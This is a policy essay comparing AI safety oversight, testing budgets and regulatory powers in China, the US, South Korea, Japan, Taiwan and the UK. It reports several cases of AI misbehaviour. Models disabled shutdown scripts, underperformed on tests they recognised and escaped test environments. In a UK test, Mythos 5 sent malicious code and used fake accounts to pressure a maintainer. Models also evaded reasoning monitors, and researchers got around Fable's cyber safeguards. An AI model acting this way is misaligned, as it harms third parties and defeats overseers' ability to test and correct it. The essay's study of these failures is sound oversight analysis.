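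Testing whether a model is dangerous would be harder than adding more questions. An official can ask a chatbot about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and judge the answer in seconds, but finding out whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus takes biologists and a lot of time. Tests would also miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous in one answer out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain no example about 90 percent of the time. A model that can recognize when it is being tested might never fail a test.

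The registration rule applies only to services offered to the public in China. A company can train a model and use it for its own research without registering it, though the period before public release matters most for some of the worst dangers, such as theft or loss of control. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies partly filled this gap by telling universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. An earlier draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exemption. Some high-risk projects need a further review by outside experts. But the developer's own committee usually does the first review, which creates the same conflict of interest as having Boeing's employees certify Boeing's planes.

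Officials sometimes loosen a rule when companies find it inconvenient. A draft regulation on AI companions would have required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final version, which took effect in July 2026, only requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The chapter that had been about regulating these services is now about "promotion and regulation". But the same revision also banned virtual romantic partners for children.

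### Control of speech and control of models

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. According to Lee, he began with political security. He warned that hostile forces could spread fake audio and video, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and tighter management of online information, but not slower development.

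Some of this also protects ordinary people, since a label that exposes a forged speech also exposes a forged phone call from a relative. But most of it does nothing about a model that can attack a power grid, and it may draw effort away from that danger. Lee writes that Chinese developers usually worry less about future dangerous abilities than about politically sensitive output, which can threaten their business right away. A small company with only a few safety engineers will probably assign them to the problems that could shut it down soonest.

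Tests show a similar gap between what AI agents say and what they do. In early 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many didn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is what one would expect from companies that answer to a content regulator, though the gap may shrink, since Chinese developers have filtered text for years and agents are new.

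Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, is more hopeful about the party's motives. She argues that a leadership obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. Her argument is plausible for a model that escapes everyone's control, but less so for one that obeys the state and harms someone else.

### The third safety framework

Catastrophic risks get much more attention in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee drew up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and released on September 14. It relays industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, recognized a test and deliberately did badly, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and could develop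 in ways people can't foresee or control.

The same framework makes promoting innovation the first priority and promises new products some room for mistakes and correction in supervised trials, known as sandboxes. Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software, so an official could count a new chip factory as a contribution to AI safety.

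MIRI records that in July Xi Jinping had called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The framework repeats that list almost word for word, which suggests that a leader's speech can shape a technical committee's work within two months. The speech was not the only influence, though. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the previous version, alongside the party's usual focus on information content.

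The framework's recommendations are not law. In an interview for CCTV News's *News 1+1* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise a company. That gives it some force, because companies in China rarely win disputes with their regulators. It also leaves developers unsure which recommendations officials will check.

Binding rules have come more slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms instead of frontier risks. China also added an AI clause to its Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, and two of them have called for measures against extreme risks such as loss of control. In April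 2026, articles in state media responded that conditions weren't ripe for such a law. By late November, Thorbecke reports, officials had announced plans for legislation covering the whole life of an AI system. She quotes Wang Ruomeng, an official of the economic planning commission, as saying that safety is "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone."

### State testers and anonymous results

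CAICT has tested AI models for safety since 2024. In February 2026 it expanded its tests to cover frontier dangers, including deception, loss of control and help with weapons. The change was overdue because the results it published in 2025 covered only false statements and the security of coding models. The early 2026 results covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI couldn't tell when CAICT would test the rest.

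CAICT's testing is weakened by the fact that CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry, and that companies choose whether to be tested. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes an invitation to register. CAICT also leaves the names of the models out of its published results. Anonymity may persuade more companies to take part, just as it persuaded American pilots to report their mistakes to NASA. Airlines can still learn from NASA's anonymous reports which procedures to change, but a hospital can't tell from CAICT's results whether an agent it bought is among those found unsafe.

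In a 2025 report, CAICT accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That ranking is understandable for an institute that tests products already on sale, but it makes less sense as a national priority, because a small chance of an enormous disaster can matter more than frequent minor harms. The incidents in Framework 3.0 have also made "unlikely soon" harder to defend. CAICT's tests seem to have changed faster than its ranking, since it added loss of control to them within months.

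Other Chinese experts are more worried. Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned that summer that self-improving AI systems could escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University thinks the danger of AI helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has already risen from low to medium, though he expects fully autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wants an emergency system that involves several ministries and regular drills. China's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

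China's nearest equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025. Its Chinese name translates as a research network on AI development and safety (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and "network" is more accurate than "association" because the body connects existing universities and institutes. Its main job so far has been to represent China in international discussions. It can't order a developer to hand over a model, and it depends largely on its members' staff and computers.

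One of those members, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, does much of the serious technical work. Its frontier risk framework covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release, while one that crosses a "red line" must not be developed or deployed any further. When the laboratory and Concordia AI tested leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line.

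That result is out of date. Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors frontier models from several countries and gives each a risk index. The index rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with its safeguards. An early report from the platform, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest index had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks and 50 percent for loss of control. By August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Its May report had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

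Among private developers in the early edition, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices in every category. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax had early spikes in risk, followed by declines in some categories. The Chinese companies therefore started behind on safeguards and then partly caught up. Concordia AI has since joined TC260's working group on AI safety, which would give it more reason to flatter Chinese models than to criticize them.

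Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai laboratory, chairs that working group, which TC260 set up in March 2026. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". His role gives people who understand frontier models a direct part in writing national standards, much as Evans would recommend. But the laboratory also builds its own models, and although it can refuse to cross its red lines, it cannot stop DeepSeek from crossing them.

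### What private developers publish

For years, Chinese companies published very little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 percent, or about 31 models. This figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because a list that long must include many small or specialized versions of the same models, and few developers anywhere wrote safety reports in 2021. A fairer comparison would count only the most capable model each Chinese and American company released each year. Even so, 31 reports in almost six years is a poor record for one of the world's two leading AI industries.

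A company that publishes no safety results may still have tested its models. Lee relays a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Outsiders can't learn from such tests or check their quality. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risk. Its reviewers still found that companies' disclosures, including those of American companies, left out important dangers, and judged that outside reviews were far from independent.

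Private companies' safety practices changed noticeably in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its new Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to carry out cyberattacks. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's newsletter of October 15.

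The companies deserve most of the credit, because Chinese law doesn't seem to have required these changes. The government probably helped, since Framework 3.0 had just appeared, a new law was on the way, and a company that already tests for loss of control will find it easier to comply. But foreign warnings about AI were also prominent that autumn, and Chinese developers follow them closely. The timing fits both explanations. It would be easier to tell them apart if a company without foreign customers had made the same changes, or if the companies had stopped once officials lost interest.

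The state laboratory in Shanghai published red lines more than a year before Tencent's report. It doesn't depend on sales, so it had less to lose by describing how its models might become dangerous. But far more people use the private companies' models, so a modest safety improvement at Tencent or ByteDance may prevent more harm than an excellent framework at the state laboratory.

### Stopping a model and hearing about it

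The Chinese government can stop a product faster than almost any other government. In July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's dominant ride-hailing app, four days after the company sold shares in New York. The agency didn't need a court's approval, and it could presumably have a chatbot removed the same way. It can also refuse to register one.

So far the government has used this power to address concerns such as data and political content, and no rule specifies which dangerous capabilities would trigger it. The power is also much weaker against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Framework 3.0 notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that a developer can't repair every copy. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai,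 argue that China lacks good ways to assess open models or track their spread, and they propose a permanent center to do this.

China's industrial policy on open-source models conflicts with its safety policy. The premier's 2026 report to the legislature praised Chinese models for leading the world in open source and promised the open-source community more support. A regulator who wanted to keep one of those models private would be interfering with a national success. Companies have begun to restrict releases a little on their own. Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing the weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

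The government may be willing to restrict models too. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. China had new export controls on AI by the end of October, though Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases. Export controls would keep a dangerous model away from foreigners, but Chinese users could still misuse it.

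Officials can act on a problem only if someone tells them about it, and China looks weakest here. Its best testing institute withholds the names of the models that fail. Whistleblowers still have no dependable legal protection. One group of scholars included such protection in a draft AI law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), but the legislature hasn't passed an AI law.

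The OpenClaw warnings show that bad news about AI can spread quickly in China. People forwarded a People's Daily report on one of them more than 100,000 times on the messaging app WeChat. But OpenClaw began abroad, and no minister had promised that it was safe. Bad news might not spread as quickly about a Chinese model that a province had just installed in all its hospitals.

Foreign governments also have a stake in how well AI incidents are reported within China. According to the White House, China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for telling each other about incidents involving superintelligent AI. Beijing can pass on only what Chinese developers and local officials have reported to it.

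## What other governments' AI programs do about safety

A report from Beijing about an AI incident would help the United States only if someone in the US government could assess it. The government's center for testing AI models gets $10 million a year, while the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up science, has about $5 billion. The United Kingdom has no large frontier developer, yet it spends about eight times as much as the United States on testing other countries' models.

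| | Money to promote AI | Money for safety testing | Testing staff | Access to models before release | Legal power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $5 billion for Genesis (July 2026) | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Missing | Voluntary agreements (2026) | No general power, but officials used export controls in June 2026 |
| South Korea | 10.1 trillion won, about $7 billion (2026 budget request) | Missing | Missing | Voluntary, though developers of the very largest models must report on risks (2026) | A ministry can order a company to stop breaking the AI law (2026) |
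| Japan | 387 billion yen, about $2.5 billion (fiscal 2026) | Missing | About 30, with plans for 200 (late 2025) | Voluntary (2025) | None in the AI law (2025) |
| Taiwan | Missing | Missing | Missing | Voluntary (2025) | None in the AI law (2026) |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion over several years (2025) | £66 million a year (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Voluntary (2026) | None for the testing institute (2025) |

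A government may still spend money where a figure is missing. The promotion figures also cover different things. The American one covers a single program, the South Korean one covers a whole year's AI budget, and the Japanese one includes data centers and AI for robots.

### What Genesis pays for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The department is connecting its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data to AI systems, and outside partners had committed more than $800 million by July 2026, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several agencies are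 contributing to the mission's $5 billion.

Some of this money may come at the expense of other research. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal science funding is set to fall in 2027. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis.

It is hard to establish how much of Genesis concerns AI safety. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year and announces 12 larger awards worth $159 million. Nine of the 12 deal with fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare earths, enzymes, microchips, particle accelerators and quantum computing, not with making AI itself safer.

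Nine projects are a small sample. If a quarter of all Genesis projects were about AI safety, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that nine picked at random included none, and these nine weren't picked at random. Better evidence comes from the program's themes of energy, nuclear science, national security, advanced technology and health. A project on models that deceive their testers would fit awkwardly under any of them. The safety share is therefore probably small, but nobody can estimate it reliably from the award list.

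This wouldn't matter much if another agency had enough money for the work. But the 12 larger awards average about $13 million each, which is more than the testing center's annual budget.

### A testing center with three names

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

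CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's focus as national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model that ignores its user's instructions or falsifies its own records could also do great harm without fitting any of those categories.

CAISI's budget is small even by the standards of its parent agency, NIST. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the center's funding at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that even a minimal center that could run basic evaluations and write first standards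 would need $26 million a year.

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the center a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the job would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. An authorization only sets a ceiling, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

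The center has also lacked stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that its director was hired and fired within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director took over as acting head. By November nobody had filled the post permanently.

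The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer contact with the president's staff could bring the center more money and attention.

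State direction could both strengthen and weaken safety capacity, but losing the publication of findings does more damage than the small budget. A better-funded center that reports only to the White House would find more faults, but hospitals, foreign testers and rival developers would still not hear about them.

### The order of June 12

Until June 2026, it was unclear whether the US government could stop a commercial AI model. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order meant, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country the global leader in AI. It asked agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the order expressly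 disclaims any power to require a license for developing or distributing a model. Ten days after the order was signed, however, the Commerce Department required a license for two models.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and Mythos has fewer. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Their report reached the government.

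On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

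The government didn't publish the letter, but a reporter saw a copy. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. He relied on a provision the department had never used before, in a 2018 export control law.

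The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held, in three published opinions, that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. Officials had often sent private letters restricting chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive.

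On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. If 1 percent of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That is one reason Anthropic also monitors for repeated attempts.

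### Safety or national security?

The letter's terms suggest that national security was the main purpose. Lutnick restricted access by nationality, whereas a safety regulator would normally restrict a product according to what it can do or who might be hurt. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital lost access. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he again cited "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Bove (2026) reports that he also spoke of ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is not how engineers use the word.

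The order did relate to safety. It came after a safeguard failed and ended with a better one in place. A foreign intelligence service using Fable to break into a power company would also be a safety problem.

Fable may not have been dangerous enough to justify the order. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same software flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but others can easily check its claim, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If the claim is right, the same ability was still freely available in other models after the order removed Fable.

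Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about this in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, who did the tests, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the fault before ordering it to stop. At a hearing in July, export control chief Jeffrey Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results.

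Some people suspected that the government restricted Anthropic's models out of a grudge, because the administration had blacklisted the company earlier in the year over its limits on military use. But Anthropic wasn't the only target. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI was treated more lightly, though, since it received a request before launch and not an order after it, as Anthropic did.

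A government that owned no part of Anthropic used export law to shut off a globally used product within hours. That speed is the most important fact for the larger dispute over state direction. Supporters of nationalization can no longer say that only an owner could do this. Export law would give the government little power over a lab that kept a dangerous model to itself and employed only Americans. But the leading labs have many foreign employees, so even a threat to use export law would be hard for them to ignore.

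Kessler made a fairly plain threat when he told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. MITI similarly used coal imports to make Sumitomo Metals comply, but the steelmaker knew its quota. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures. An unpublished standard gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but it doesn't help their engineers work out which faults to look for.

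### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea has gone further than the United States in choosing AI developers. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The ministry gave them computing power and data, set a goal of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained.

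The contest has some of the discipline that Amsden admired. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, because part of its model reused trained components from Alibaba's Qwen. But this discipline applied to originality and performance. The ministry awarded 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for experts' judgments and 25 for users' opinions. Safety had no category of its own, although an expert could still have marked a model down for being dangerous.

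The same ministry enforces the AI Basic Act, which came into force on January 22, 2026. The act requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report to the ministry. When the act took effect, officials said that no model anywhere yet met all the conditions for this rule. The act also covers "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, which is more than Japan's or Taiwan's AI law allows. However, the maximum fine for defying such an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

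South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute that also answers to the science ministry. One minister therefore has the same dual mandate, overseeing the contest, the rules and the testers. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister at the time of the first elimination, had run LG's AI research laboratory until he joined the government in 2025. LG's team came first, but its model also did well on outside benchmarks, and nothing suggests that the scoring was unfair. Still, a tester who found a serious fault in LG's model would have had to report it to a minister who used to run the laboratory.

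South Korea's privacy commission, which is outside the ministry, has shown more independence. In February 2025 it got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app for about two months because of how the app handled personal data. DeepSeek was a foreign company with no South Korean minister behind it, so this was easier than stopping the national champion would be.

### Japan and Taiwan legislate without penalties

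Japan's AI law took full effect in September 2025. It created a headquarters led by the prime minister to plan how Japan develops AI and handles its risks. The government can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but the law gives it no power to fine them or order a model withdrawn. The law's defenders argue that Japan lags in using AI and that existing laws already cover most harms.

Advice can work on companies that care what the government thinks. In January 2026, after people used xAI's Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that hosts Grok, to improve its safeguards. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had stronger powers and opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue and lets a court block a service. X tightened its rules soon afterward under pressure from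 several countries, so it is hard to tell how much Japan's request contributed.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which METI supervises. METI is also paying for a Japanese foundation model, and it housed the nuclear regulator at the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident. The AI arrangement is less worrying than the nuclear one because about ten government bodies take part in the institute, and because it writes guides and test methods instead of licensing anything. In late 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff of about 30 quickly and eventually reach 200, roughly the size of the British institute. The larger staff would improve the tests but wouldn't give anyone the authority to act on the results.

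Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025, and it took effect the next month. It lists principles such as safety, transparency and accountability, and requires the digital ministry to develop a way to classify AI systems by risk. Like Japan's law, it has no penalties of its own. The National Science and Technology Council, the act's lead agency, also funds TAIDE, a language model for local use built on Meta's Llama. A fault in Llama could pass into TAIDE, and Taiwanese officials have no authority over Meta's training.

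Taiwan's digital ministry opened an evaluation center in December 2023 that checks language models for qualities such as accuracy, fairness and security. The National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, examined five Chinese AI products in 2025 and warned the public about their data collection and political bias. Taiwan has obvious reasons to fear Chinese software, but testing only Chinese products won't show whether a hospital in Taipei can trust an American or Taiwanese one.

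### British testers without a British lab

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a state can build safety capacity without steering a national champion. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company, and the most important decisions about frontier models are made in California.

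A test the institute ran in July 2026 went wrong. It gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards turned off and the internet connected. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its account in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said no harm had resulted.

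The institute's staff then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the exercise, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic called the original behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

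In December the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out the reasoning that testers read for signs of deception. Models had also become better at following instructions to control what their reasoning shows. In tests where researchers told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute judged that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

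Both reports contain bad news that a ministry with a model to sell might have preferred to withhold, and the first also disclosed that the institute had mistakenly left the internet connected. This supports the view that independence depends partly on having no model to defend. The British case is imperfect evidence, because the institute belongs to the department that promotes AI, which has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a British minister loses much less from a fault in an American model than a South Korean minister would from a fault in the national one.

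The institute's weakness is that it was created without legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Developers decide which models it gets, how early, and whether it can test them without safeguards. They have mostly cooperated, because a respected outside test helps reassure customers and governments, but a company in a hurry could give the testers three days instead of three weeks.

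The June order showed that the institute also depended on Washington. It had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but on a plain reading of Lutnick's letter, its British staff were foreign nationals who needed an American license to continue. The July test of Mythos took place only because the controls had ended. A government that wanted the fault in Fable fixed quickly would have wanted more people looking for it, including the institute's staff, who are some of the most experienced testers in the world.

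### Who pays for the tests

Private labs can move faster than any of these governments. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic transferred staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Congress spent more than a month discussing how many experts CAISI should be allowed to hire. But Anthropic gave no headcount, so the size of its effort can't be compared with the British institute's 100 technical staff.

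Safety spending is also hard to define inside a company, because work such as training a model to follow instructions improves both its alignment and its sales. Government testers are easier to count because they only do testing, but this clarity makes the public figures look more useful than they are. If a researcher and the necessary computing time cost $500,000 a year, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 20 people to cover every leading developer.

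Developers are now offering to fill the gap. After the June order, Anthropic promised technical staff to work alongside government testers and "a significant compute allocation" for their research. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to an alignment research fund led by the British institute. These offers are useful, but they also make testers depend on the companies they examine, much as Boeing's regulator came to depend on Boeing's employees. A company could weaken its own examiner by giving less the next year.

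A compulsory fee would avoid this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and a reactor owner that dislikes an inspection can't withhold payment. The $100 million Obernolte proposed for CAISI would come to about $17 million for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September.
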